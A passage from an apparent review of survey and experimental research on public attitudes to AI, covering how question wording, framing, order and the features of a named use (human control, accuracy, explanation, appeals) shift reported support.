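In 2023, women rated AI about half a point higher for diagnosis than for ending a therapy, and men rated it about 0.7 points higher. Both differences are larger than any change over time in the table, including the one that followed the arrival of ChatGPT.

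People also wanted more human control over insurance premiums and loans, although these decisions have little to do with chatbots. This suggests that people's general attitude to AI changed, as well as their views of particular uses. The change varied between language groups. The share who wanted only humans to decide on ending a therapy rose from 30% to 56% among French speakers, but from 28% to 32% among German speakers. The survey is not enough to establish that generative AI caused the decline, because other events in those 17 months might explain it and there was no comparison group of people who had not heard of ChatGPT.

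### How well a general attitude predicts comfort with particular uses

Psychologists measure general attitudes with a set of statements instead of a single question, because the quirks of individual statements tend to cancel out. *Initial validation of the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* describes one such set, the GAAIS, which Schepman and Rodway developed with 99 British workers in May 2019. The scale has 12 positive statements about benefits and enthusiasm and eight negative ones about dangers and unease. The same workers also said how comfortable they were with AI performing 42 tasks taken from newspaper stories.

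The uses of AI formed two groups based on participants' comfort ratings. One group consisted mostly of tasks involving large amounts of data or automation, such as translating speech or discovering new molecules, and had an average rating of 4.05 out of 5. The other consisted mostly of tasks needing human judgement, such as selecting staff or acting as a family doctor, and averaged 2.77.

| Part of the GAAIS | Correlation with comfort: data and automation | Correlation with comfort: human judgement |
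|---|---|---|
| Positive statements | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Negative statements (scored so that higher means more favourable) | 0.46 | 0.36 |

These are strong relationships by the standards of attitude research. The square of a correlation is the share of the differences between people on one measure that the other accounts for, and here it ranges from 13% to 46%. But the scale only predicts who will be more comfortable than other people, not which tasks people will accept. The positive statements correlated about equally with comfort in both groups of tasks, although comfort was more than a point higher for one group than for the other.

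In the 1970s, the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen argued that an attitude best predicts behaviour when both are equally specific about four elements: the action, its target, the context and the time. An attitude to AI specifies only the target. A question about whether people would let AI read their own scan at their local hospital next month specifies all four, so the answers should be a much better guide to what they would do. A general attitude should predict a person's behaviour across many situations better than in any one of them, because the peculiarities of each situation average out.

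The same reasoning applies to comfort ratings, although they are not behaviour. The correlations of 0.65 and 0.68 are with averages over 13 and ten tasks. A rough calculation from the published reliability of those averages gives a typical correlation of about 0.45 with a single task. The positive part of the GAAIS would then explain only about a fifth of the variation in people's comfort with a single use, such as AI that selects staff. All the ratings came from a small sample in one sitting, and any attempt by people to keep their answers consistent would have raised the correlations.

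Across the 42 tasks, comfort with AI rose with its perceived capability (a correlation of 0.83), but there were exceptions. Of the 99 participants, 71 thought AI was better than people at using facial recognition to fine jaywalkers, but only 37 were comfortable with this use.

### One attitude or several

A single score for general attitude makes sense only if people's answers mostly rise and fall together. Schepman and Rodway found that their data fell well short of the usual standards for combining positive and negative statements, so they advise reporting two scores, one for each type of statement. Someone can be both enthusiastic about AI's benefits and afraid of it, as many respondents were in Quinnipiac's poll.

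Research on a later scale, the ATTARI-12, led to a different conclusion. The scale has 12 statements, half positive and half negative, about what people think of AI, how they feel about it and what they would do with it. *An economical measure of attitudes towards artificial intelligence* (Gnambs, Stein and colleagues, 2024) summarises evidence that the answers reflect essentially one attitude and that scores relate to attitudes towards specific AI technologies. When people took the test again, their scores correlated at 0.80 with their first scores. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have no opinion of AI and make up their answers on the spot, although the answer to a single survey question would be less stable than an average of 12 answers.

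Gnambs and colleagues then asked 1,083 people in Germany about AI in work, health care and education, using three statements for each area. A model with one general attitude fitted the answers poorly, while a model with separate attitudes for the three areas and for thoughts, feelings and intended behaviour fitted well. A model that combined a general attitude with more specific ones fitted almost as well, and its general attitude accounted for about 67% of the variation the answers shared. Scores for health care and education correlated at 0.51, so many people who liked AI in one area liked it less in the other.

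The average scores for the three areas were nearly the same, between 2.31 and 2.48 on a scale from 0 to 4. But opinion varied within a broad area, as it did in Quinnipiac's poll. In Brauner's study, AI that diagnoses patients had a positive value, while AI that decides on their treatment had a negative one.

Urbina and Smirnov (2024), in *The Nature of Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Among Mass Publics*, analysed more than 50 questions that Pew had put to over 5,000 US adults in November 2021. They found 12 groups of related answers, with mostly low to moderate correlations between attitudes. Four of the groups were about facial recognition, covering public surveillance, bias, policing and commercial use. The exact number of groups is unreliable, because one of the rules used to choose it tends to produce too many, and questions can cluster simply because their wording is similar.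 Even so, these data give little sign of a single public attitude to facial recognition or to AI in general.

The evidence as a whole suggests that people have a general leaning towards or against AI, which affects their views of particular uses. But the effect is too weak for a question about AI in general to replace a question about a specific use.

### Does a general question average over different uses?

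People's opinions of different uses of AI differ, so the uses they picture when they hear a general question can affect their answers. In the British study, 89 of the 99 participants were comfortable with AI translating speech, but only seven were comfortable with AI that listens in on homes to predict relationship breakdowns. This gap of about 83 percentage points is much larger than the 16-point fall in Quinnipiac's figures when "medical advances" became "health care". The participants also answered the same question, with the same options, about both uses.

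The German ratings show how much a short list can mislead. If an analyst drew five of the 71 statements at random and averaged their value ratings, the result would fall between roughly −38 and just below zero in about 95% of draws. Nearly every list would give a negative average, but some would suggest strong hostility and others indifference. Pollsters do not choose uses at random, so their lists could differ even more.

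O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, found much smaller differences. In May 2021 they asked each of 3,524 US adults about AI in general and about three of six applications: predictive policing, automation of work, medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, personalised content and autonomous weapons. Public support was largely similar across the six, even after the researchers excluded inattentive respondents. By contrast, a second sample of 425 master's students who had taken an AI course overwhelmingly supported medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and automation of work, but was wary of predictive policing, personalised content and autonomous weapons.

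The design may have narrowed the differences. Before each set of questions, respondents read two sentences giving a benefit and a danger of the application, which could have pulled opinions towards the middle. Six broad topics also leave less room for variation than 100 narrow uses. But the result may instead mean that people who know little about AI rely more on their general view of it when they judge a use.

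O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest where that leaning might come from. They tested a model in which people's background and cultural values (individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and scepticism about technology) affect how much they expect to benefit from AI. In the model, background, values and expected benefit all affect support for using and regulating AI. The model fitted the data better when it included direct links from the values to opinions of AI. Expected benefit was related to support for using AI but not to support for regulating it. They assumed that expecting a benefit leads to support, but a model in which support leads to expecting a benefit might fit equally well.

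Someone might therefore answer a general question in two ways. They might think of several uses and average their opinions of them, or they might report a standing attitude that depends more on their view of technology than on particular uses. Changing the uses they have in mind should change the answer in the first case but make little difference in the second. The large differences between uses make averaging possible, but they do not show that people do it, because none of these studies varied what people had in mind before the general question. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* and concluded that attitudes depend heavily on the area of use, yet 99 of those studies dealt with AI in general. If people do average, many of those 99 studies measured opinions of an unspecified mixture of uses.

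Differences between uses are also hard to separate from differences in how researchers describe them. The next table compares similar uses in three of the studies.

| Area | Brauner and colleagues, value from −100 to +100 | Eriksson and colleagues, acceptability from 1 to 7 | Schepman and Rodway, number comfortable out of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Decides on hiring, promotions and terminations: −46 | Makes hiring decisions without human review: 2.73 | Selects staff: 16 |
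| Driving | Drives cars independently: 4 | Drives a car with no human on board: 3.43 | Drives a car: 35 |
| Justice | Administers justice: −43 | Determines criminal sentences without human review: 1.85 | Helps police to predict reoffending in bail decisions: 48 |
| Medicine | Carries out medical diagnoses: 16 | Diagnoses mental health conditions: 3.10 | Acts as a family doctor: 12 |

People rated the use of AI in hiring poorly in all three studies and in the Swiss survey. That agreement is impressive because the samples, mostly from online panels, came from four countries, and the researchers asked variously about value, acceptability and comfort. For justice and medicine, the ratings depend on exactly what AI would do. More people were comfortable than uncomfortable with AI that helps the police predict reoffending, while AI that passes sentence without human review was among the least acceptable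 uses on the American list. These descriptions differ in task, human control and wording ("helping" as opposed to "allowing"), so, as with Quinnipiac's question about the police, we cannot tell from the ratings which difference mattered.

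## Experiments that change only the wording of a question

Quinnipiac's questions about AI in daily life and AI that screens job applications differed in wording as well as in subject. To learn how much the wording matters, a pollster could run a split-ballot experiment, asking a random half of a sample whether they are comfortable with AI screening and the other half whether it would do more good than harm. The two halves should hold the same opinions on average, and they answer in the same week, by the same method and after the same earlier questions. If their answers differ by more than sampling error, the wording caused the difference.

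Two separate polls can disagree even when their wording is the same, so comparing them cannot show the effect of wording. In 2025 Ipsos found that 42% of Americans agreed that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks and 41% disagreed. When Second Raven put the same statement to 500 respondents that October, 50% agreed and 20% disagreed. The 21-point gap in disagreement must have come from differences in the samples, the dates or the answer options.

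A split ballot also lets an analyst divide a gap into two parts. Let G(a) be approval of AI in general under wording a, and let S(a) and S(b) be approval of a specific use under wordings a and b. Then:

G(a) − S(b) = [G(a) − S(a)] + [S(a) − S(b)]

The first bracket is the gap when both questions share a wording, and the second is the framing effect. Most polls measure only G(a) and S(b). In Quinnipiac's 2025 poll, these were 38% for daily life and 30% for job applications, a gap of eight points. How much of that gap belongs to each bracket is unknown, because Quinnipiac did not ask whether AI screening would do more good than harm.

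### Two kinds of framing

Researchers use the word "framing" in two senses, one of which is putting the same facts in different words. In an experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62% of Americans said the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. The two policies are the same, so the 16-point difference comes entirely from the wording.

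The other kind of wording change stresses some considerations over others, for instance by mentioning cures or job losses before a question about AI. Both versions may be true, but they give different information, and a respondent may learn something from either. If answers then differ, that is weaker evidence that people lack real opinions, since it is reasonable to change one's mind on hearing a new argument. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) review framing in language and include both slight changes in grammar and wholesale changes to a message.

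Rewording a question can also change the policy or project it describes. The newsletter Strength In Numbers asked 1,035 US adults about an "amnesty program" for people who had entered the country illegally, and 45% were in favour. When the question offered a path to citizenship to immigrants who had lived in the country for ten years, paid taxes and passed a background check, 76% were in favour. The second question describes a stricter policy, so someone could consistently support it and oppose the first, although the newsletter attributes the difference entirely to wording. Similarly, in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), support for an imagined AI project fell from about 42% to 21% when the description said it had no safeguards, which changed the project itself.

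### How people form an answer on the spot

The psychologist Roger Tourangeau and his colleagues describe answering a survey question as a series of steps. A person works out what the question means, recalls relevant facts and feelings, combines them into a judgement, and chooses the available answer that best matches it. For example, someone who is asked whether AI is good for society might take "AI" to mean chatbots, remember a letter that a chatbot helped write and a news story about layoffs, decide that the layoffs matter more, and choose "somewhat negative".

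Zaller's argument that people make up answers from whatever comes to mind concerns the second step. Most people have reasons to answer a question in different ways, and its wording affects which reasons they recall.

A simple model illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose that 60% of the considerations a person holds about AI are favourable, that three come to mind at random, and that the person answers with the majority. The chance of a favourable answer is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or about 65%. If the question supplies one of the three considerations and it is unfavourable, the other two must both be favourable, and the chance drops to 0.6², or 36%. The table repeats the calculation for a person who thinks of nine considerations.

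| Considerations that come to mind | Question supplies a favourable one | Question supplies none | Question supplies an unfavourable one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 84% | 65% | 36% |
| Nine | 83% | 73% | 59% |

The wording changes the chance of a favourable answer by up to 48 points for the first person and up to 24 for the second. People who have thought little about AI should therefore react more strongly to wording. The first person would also give different answers in two interviews about 46% of the time, even if their beliefs stayed the same.

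Under the model, general and specific answers can also differ without any framing. A question about AI that reads scans makes people think of medical considerations, while a question about AI that sorts job applications makes them think of applying for jobs. Whether the specific answer is higher or lower than the general one depends on which considerations the named use brings to mind.

### Question order and named parts

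Earlier questions can also bring considerations to mind. The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless found that people who had just thought about politicians involved in a scandal trusted politicians in general less, but trusted other individual politicians more. They explained that people include the recent example when they judge the whole category, but when they judge another member of the category, they compare that member with the example.

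For AI, this predicts that people will express more approval on a general question after a question about medical scans, and less after one about AI in warfare. The gap should be smaller when the specific questions come first, because the general answer then draws on the listed uses. One specific question should have the opposite effect on the next, so AI in hiring should look better after a question about AI that launches missiles. But if people take the general question to mean everything else ("and apart from medicine, what about AI?"), they may leave out the earlier example, and their general answer may move away from it.

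Pollsters guard against some of these effects. In its February 2026 questionnaire, Pew Research Center (2026) randomly reversed the order of the answer options and shuffled two questions about confidence in the government and in companies. But all respondents named the first type of AI that came to mind shortly before saying whether AI would be good for society, which means many had just been thinking of chatbots. They also all judged the effect on society before the effect on themselves. Asking half the sample each pair of questions in the opposite order would show whether either order matters.

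Breaking a category into named parts may also change answers. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found that people judge an event more likely when a description lists the ways it could happen. In one experiment, students put the chance that a random death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%. A pollster who asks about job losses, scams and accidents caused by AI should therefore find that people expect more harm than if the question were about harm as a whole, and a list of benefits should have the opposite effect. Tversky and Koehler studied judgements of likelihood, so applying their result to approval is an extrapolation.

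In a 2018 survey, Americans estimated the likelihood of named global risks, each of which would seriously harm at least a tenth of the world's population. Their average answers implied that about eight of the 15 risks would happen within ten years. Naming the risks one by one could have inflated this total, but nobody answered a single question about all of them together, so there is no answer to compare it with. The researchers suggest other reasons, such as general pessimism and a tendency to choose answers near the middle of the scale.

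### Other names for AI

That survey also included a wording experiment. The sample was 2,000 adults from YouGov's online panel, matched to the US population (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Each person saw one of three statements, chosen at random: that AI, robots, or AI and robots require careful management. Averaged over the three versions, 82% agreed and 6% disagreed, and the differences between versions were too small to distinguish from zero (Centre for the Governance of AI, *General attitudes toward AI*).

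This was a weak test of whether the wording matters. Almost everyone thinks a powerful technology needs careful management, whatever it is called, so changing the name could not shift the answers much. With about 667 people per version, a difference of roughly four points could also have gone undetected. The choice of word might matter more in a question that divides opinion, such as whether to develop AI at all.

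Before asking whether people supported developing AI, Zhang and Dafoe gave everyone a definition of AI and five examples of its use, drawn at random for each person from a list of 14 that included translation and disease diagnosis. 41% supported developing AI, 22% opposed it, 28% did neither and 10% did not know. If Schwarz and Bless are right, appealing examples would raise support. Because the examples were random, this could be tested by comparing the roughly 700 people who saw a given example with the 1,300 who did not. The chapter reports support only for the whole sample and for demographic groups, so it does not show whether the examples mattered.

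Collins and Jones (2023), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, tested how labels affect answers to questions about trust. Between July 2020 and April 2021, they asked Americans to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the people in charge of various institutions to do what is best for society. Some questions named only the institution, while others also named a tool it used. Each person answered only one question, which rules out order effects.

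| Tool named in the question | Trust in companies | Trust in police precincts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.76 | 4.53 |
| Artificial intelligence systems | 3.34 | 3.73 |
| Machine learning algorithms | 3.47 | 3.98 |
| Smartphone apps | 3.53 | 4.32 |
| Implicit bias training | 3.29 | 4.02 |
| Mindfulness training | 3.90 | 4.50 |

The choice between "artificial intelligence systems" and "machine learning algorithms" comes closest to a pure change of wording, since machine learning is the basis of most modern AI. Trust was lower with "artificial intelligence", by 0.13 points for companies and 0.25 for the police. Collins and Jones compared each label only with the question that named no tool, not with the other label, so at least the smaller difference could be due to chance.

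Mentioning AI at all had a larger effect, but it also gives respondents a fact about the institution. Some of the effect was not specific to AI. Mentioning smartphone apps lowered trust in companies by more than half as much as mentioning AI did, but trust in the police by only about a quarter as much.

The effect of mentioning AI also depended on the institution. Trust in hospitals fell from 4.38 to 4.02, while trust in government agencies rose from 3.05 to 3.24. In all four cases, trust moved towards about 3.3, falling for the three institutions that started higher and rising for the one that started lower. People may have averaged their trust in the institution with a fairly low opinion of AI. A simple dislike of the words "artificial intelligence" would have lowered trust in all four institutions.

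### Language that makes AI sound human

Critics often object to describing AI with words such as "thinks" and "decides", which they say make the systems seem more capable than they are. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such words change opinion. Between January and May 2026, they gave Americans with no background in computer science seven or eight pages of articles about large language models or recommendation systems. The articles came in two versions that differed only in wording. Where one said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading, and the final sample of 815 included only those who passed a reading test.

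The researchers measured 13 opinions, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether AI will replace doctors and whether it is good for society. They compared the average change in opinion between the two versions using Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than another. When they combined both technologies, 12 of the 13 comparisons favoured the hypothesis that human-like language made no difference, and the other was inconclusive. For language models alone, they found weak evidence that human-like language affected one opinion, whether AI will match human teachers. One weak result among 13 comparisons is not surprising.

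A fifth group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, which tested whether opinions could shift in a single session. Afterwards, they saw AI's effect on society as less positive and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they worried more about losing control of AI, although the articles discussed that danger directly. This part of the study compares people only with their own earlier answers, so some may have changed their answers because they guessed what the researchers expected.

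The content of the articles mattered more than how human they made AI sound. The experiment tested one session of reading and did not vary the survey questions, so years of exposure or a loaded word in a question could still have an effect. Hou and colleagues cite two earlier experiments, on human-like descriptions and on labels such as "trustworthy", that also found no overall effect on judgements of AI products.

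### Adding a benefit or a risk

Adding a sentence about AI's benefits or risks has a small effect on support. For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, researchers showed some Americans a sentence suggesting that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, and others a sentence suggesting that it could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the frightening one and 58% with neither sentence. Adding pictures, including menacing robots from films, made no difference.

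Longer texts change answers more. In a May 2024 experiment with about 3,000 US adults, one group read a mock news article of just over 400 words on how AI would benefit health care, jobs, public safety and education. Another group read an article on the same topics that stressed the dangers, and a control group read only a short definition of AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, the hopeful article raised ratings of AI's future effects by 0.40 points and the alarming one lowered them by 0.80. Support for developing AI moved in the same directions.

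The size of these effects is somewhat uncertain. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to skip, so the groups may have differed in patience. Unlike ordinary survey questions, the articles also contained 400 words of argument, with reasons and examples, so people may have changed their minds because of what they learned.

Other recent experiments found effects in the same direction. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, presented AI's environmental effects as good or bad to 2,142 Americans. The positive version made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, found modest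 effects that varied with the format. In their interactive experiment with 868 people, framing worked indirectly, by reducing fear.

In spring 2024, 1,491 members of a US probability panel read short news excerpts about advances in linguistics, medicine and dating for *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025). One group, chosen at random, read only about advances that involved AI, and the other read only about advances that did not. People trusted the AI advances less, and the difference was smallest in medicine and largest in dating. This resembles the pattern in opinion polls, but the two groups read about different inventions. In dating, the AI group read about chatbot companions such as Replika, so they may have distrusted artificial partners rather than AI in general.

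### From an abstract goal to concrete measures

The most direct test of the gap between general and specific support would be to ask half of a sample about AI as a whole and the other half the same question about a named use. None of these AI experiments did this. The nearest substitute comes from research on income inequality.

International surveys often ask whether the government should be responsible for reducing income differences between rich and poor. Researchers put this question to 1,000 US adults and asked roughly half of them to explain in their own words what they had in mind when they answered. Only 3% mentioned both taxing high earners and helping people on low incomes, the policies that scholars usually assume the question is about. Another 23% mentioned one of the two, and about 40% restated the goal of reducing inequality without naming any measure.

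In April 2020, the researchers gave 1,500 other US adults one of four versions of the question, all with the same four answer options. The most abstract version was about reducing income differences and did not mention the government. In the most concrete version, the government would use progressive taxes and social assistance. Support was 72% for the most concrete version, about nine points higher than for the standard question and 13 points higher than for the most abstract.

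Agreement fell when Prothro and Grigg moved from democratic principles to particular cases, but here spelling out the measures raised it. More specific wording can therefore raise or lower agreement, depending on what the details are and whom they affect. People with high incomes were 14 points more likely than people with low incomes to favour the abstract version, but 17 points less likely to favour the concrete one. This 31-point change in the difference between the two groups was more than twice as large as the change in overall support.

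Similarly, a question about AI in hiring might make employers more favourable and job applicants less so, while overall support barely changed. But political ideology strongly predicted answers to every version of the inequality question, so people did not discard their general outlook when asked about specific measures.

Even this experiment changed more than the wording. Someone who wanted to reduce inequality through a higher minimum wage could favour the goal but reject the taxes in the concrete version, so the two versions were different questions for that person.

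### How much of the gap wording can explain

In Quinnipiac's 2025 poll, the gap between daily life and the average of the four tasks was five points. Two opposite sentences about AI moved support by four points, and the concrete version of the inequality question moved it by nine. Wording could plausibly create a gap of that size, hide a larger one or reverse its direction. The polls with and without a middle answer suggest that the answer options can have an equal or larger effect.

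In Pew's 2024 survey, positive answers were 36 points more common for medical care than for personal relationships, although the wording and answer options were the same. None of the experiments with short changes of wording produced an effect nearly that large. Even the 16-point fall between Quinnipiac's questions on "medical advances" and "health care", which may be partly an effect of wording, is less than half as large. Framing probably explains much of why polls disagree about the size and direction of the gap, but little of why people prefer some uses to others.

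This estimate is rough because researchers have mostly tested names for the technology and texts about its effects, and have paid less attention to the verbs that differ from poll to poll, such as "approve", "support" and "be comfortable with". An experiment with four random groups could measure both parts of the gap. Two groups would judge AI in general and two would judge AI that screens job applications. In each pair, one group would be asked whether they approve and the other whether they are comfortable. Each group would need about 1,600 people to give a four-in-five chance of detecting a five-point difference between any two groups when opinion is evenly divided. The total of roughly 6,300 is only a little larger than the samples of over 5,000 that Pew already uses.

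## Experiments that change one feature of the use described

Naming a use in a question about AI gives people new facts, so they may have good reason to answer differently. This differs from replacing "approve" with "be comfortable", which leaves the AI system in the question unchanged. People asked about AI that screens job applications, for example, learn what the system does, what is at stake and who might gain from it.

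Vignette experiments can show which of these facts matter. A conjoint experiment is a vignette experiment that varies several features at once, so researchers can compare their effects.

### How to read an average effect

In a conjoint experiment for *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 US job seekers which of two hiring systems they would rather be evaluated by. Each person made eight such choices. A table described each system by six features, which the researchers set at random.

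Because the features varied independently, systems that offered an appeal were, on average, the same in every other respect as systems that did not. The effect of an appeal is therefore a simple subtraction:

effect = % chosen among systems with an appeal − % chosen among systems without one

Including an appeal made a system 15.6 percentage points more likely to be chosen. Respondents had to choose one system from each pair, so the average system was chosen half the time. This means that systems with an appeal were chosen about 58% of the time and those without one about 42%.

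| Change to the hiring system | Effect on the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | +28.7 points |
| AI screens and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI deciding alone | +25.7 points |
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | +28.5 points |
| Human review after a rejection (appeal) | +15.6 points |
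| Option of a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 points |
| Meaningful explanation of the decision | +12.8 points |
| Independent audit for bias | +6.8 points |

The effect of accuracy depends on the range of error rates the researchers chose. If they had compared 30% with 28%, accuracy would have looked unimportant next to human involvement.

An average effect also does not show what most people prefer, because it combines the number of people on each side with the strength of their preferences. Suppose that 60 out of 100 job seekers slightly prefer that AI decide alone, and choose that option in 55% of the pairs that differ on this feature. The other 40 strongly prefer a human, and choose the human option in 90% of those pairs. Overall, the human option is chosen 63% of the time, although most of the job seekers prefer AI.

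Quinnipiac's question about AI that screens job applications mentioned none of these six features. Respondents had to guess whether a person would make the final decision and how often the tool would be wrong. The published effects imply that job seekers chose a system about 32% of the time when AI decided alone and about 61% of the time when AI made suggestions to a human. Two people with the same preferences could therefore give Quinnipiac opposite answers because they pictured different tools.

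### A general statement compared with three named uses

*Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"* (Kreps, George and colleagues, 2023) reports an October 2022 experiment that compared support for AI in general with support for specific uses. The researchers randomly assigned 1,008 US adults to seven groups. The control group read only that advancements in AI had led to new technologies. The other groups read about armed drones, driverless cars or social media moderation, with AI either enhancing or replacing human judgement. Everyone then rated their support.

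Support was lower in the groups that read about a specific use. It fell most, by about 18%, for AI that replaced human judgement in moderating social media. The difference came from an experiment, not from comparing two mismatched poll questions.

But Kreps and colleagues chose those three uses because scholars regarded them as the most hotly debated. No group read about weather forecasting or fraud detection, which Americans accept more readily. The word "advancements" may also have made AI in general sound better, as "medical advances" probably did in Quinnipiac's poll. The experiment shows that naming a contentious use can lower support, but we would need to test a wider range of uses to know whether naming any use does so.

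### Human control

Polls find some of the strongest objections to AI when it could kill someone without a person's permission. Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues asked 1,586 Americans which military uses of AI were ethically permissible, in research for the US Air Force in 2017 and 2018 (*Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). About 17% accepted missiles that search for and destroy enemy targets without human authorisation, and almost 70% objected. When the statement required human authorisation, the percentages roughly reversed. Average agreement rose from 2.20 to 3.82 on a scale from 1 to 5.

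The researchers did not assign respondents to different versions, so this was not an experiment, although people often treat it as one. Everyone judged both statements, along with 24 others, so people could notice that the two differed on authorisation. The second statement also said that such missiles were permissible "only if" they had human authorisation. A person who opposed the missiles altogether might agree with that as a minimum safeguard, while a person who would allow them without authorisation had a reason to disagree. The item therefore partly measures how strongly people insist on human control.

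The survey included several other pairs of similar statements:

| More accepted use | Average | Less accepted use | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fighter jet takes control from a pilot who is losing concentration and returns to base | 4.06 | The jet takes control and destroys all remaining targets | 2.75 |
| Armed drones protect US soldiers from an attacking drone swarm | 4.13 | Armed drones attack enemy combatants | 3.15 |
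| Autonomous weapons when the enemy is winning with autonomous weapons | 3.82 | Autonomous weapons when the enemy is winning without them | 3.05 |

The machine overrules a human in both versions of the first pair, yet the averages differ by 1.3 points. People evidently care about what the machine does with its control as well as who has control. The third pair suggests that they also consider what the other side is doing.

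These answers are now eight years old, but recent surveys are broadly consistent with them. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. A defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention had the lowest support in every country, though average support for it was below the middle of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom. In a poll of 1,976 US adults by the think tank ITIF, *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 79% said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force.

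Randomised evidence gives a much smaller figure. Besides their experiment on named uses, Kreps and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment on cars, drones, surgery, police surveillance and social media moderation. Full autonomy, compared with full human control, lowered support by 0.13 points on a five-point scale. A system that could switch between human and machine control received about as much support as one that a human controlled throughout.

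The difference in Morgan and colleagues' survey was 1.62 points, about 12 times as large. Part of the reason is surely that a missile kills people and a content filter does not, so averaging over five areas dilutes the effect of human control over weapons. The design of the question probably also accounts for some of the difference, because Kreps and colleagues mentioned autonomy as one feature among four, whereas the missile statements differed only in autonomy. However, human involvement had a large effect even as one of six features in the hiring experiment, where the system would judge the respondents themselves.

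### Accuracy, explanation and fairness

In the conjoint experiment by Kreps and colleagues, accuracy affected support more than autonomy did. Raising a system's accuracy from 85% to 90% increased support by 0.11 points, and raising it from 85% to 99% increased support by 0.39 points. Police surveillance had 0.16 points more support than driverless cars, while the other three areas did not differ detectably from cars. Together, all the features explained only about 2% of the variation in individual ratings.

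*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) found in seven studies with 2,475 participants that people also want AI decisions to come with an explanation. In one experiment, 84 Americans considered five uses, including hiring and vaccine allocation. On a five-point scale, they rated an explanation 0.85 points more important when the stakes were high, and 0.49 points more important when whatever the AI was allocating was scarce. Explanations remained important to people across accuracy levels from 60% to 90%.

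The researchers then had people use a slider to choose between accuracy and explainability. One end stood for an AI system that was completely accurate but impossible to explain, and the other for one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average people leaned towards accuracy, especially when stakes were high. This is understandable, because a clear explanation of a wrong decision is of little use to a patient. Real trade-offs are usually smaller, and people might accept a slightly less accurate system if it gave reasons they could check.

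The balance people prefer between accuracy and explanation also depends on the use. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members, who spent five days on the question. Jurors preferred accuracy to explanation in health care, where a patient mostly needs the diagnosis to be right. Outside health care, they valued explanation at least as highly as accuracy, partly because it gives people a chance to learn and improve their prospects. For example, a rejected job applicant can use an explanation in the next application.

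It is harder to tell from these experiments how much people care about fairness. The bias audit had the smallest effect of any feature in the hiring study, but job seekers may still care a great deal about discrimination. The researchers did not describe any system as biased, an audit gives a rejected applicant nothing to use, and people may doubt that an audit would prevent unfair results.

### Objections that better performance would not remove

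Wang and colleagues compared how much people valued an appeal at different error rates. The value hardly changed, and neither did the value of the audit or of choosing a human from the start. If people disliked AI only because it makes mistakes, they should have valued an appeal more when mistakes were common. The experiment does not show why they didn't. Job seekers may want someone to hear their case whether or not the system is usually right. They may also doubt that appeals work, or take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate.

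Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School distinguish objections to AI's performance, which should fade as AI improves, from objections of principle, which should persist however capable it becomes. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) uses 23,570 ratings of AI in 940 occupations to separate the two. Support rose when AI was described as outperforming people at lower cost, but people still rejected it in a small group of jobs, including care work and religious leadership.

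Some people are reluctant to give a task to AI even when they don't doubt its performance or object on moral principle. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people to suppose that AI could do a task completely and then say how much of it they would want AI to do. The reasons they could choose for keeping a task included enjoying it and considering it personal. Someone who enjoys cooking, for example, would still have that reason to cook if AI systems improved.

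This distinction matters when support falls after a pollster names a use. If people reject AI in medical diagnosis because they expect errors, evidence of accuracy should change their answers, but the same evidence would not address objections to AI serving as a priest.

### Self-driving cars and personal stake

Respondents may also judge a use differently when they picture themselves as the person affected. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan asked Americans about self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a greater number of people on the road. Most respondents approved of such cars and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers.

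The two answers are consistent because the policy question is about everyone's safety and the buying question is about the buyer's own. Everyone could be safer if all cars minimised deaths, but each buyer would still be safer in a car that put its passengers first.

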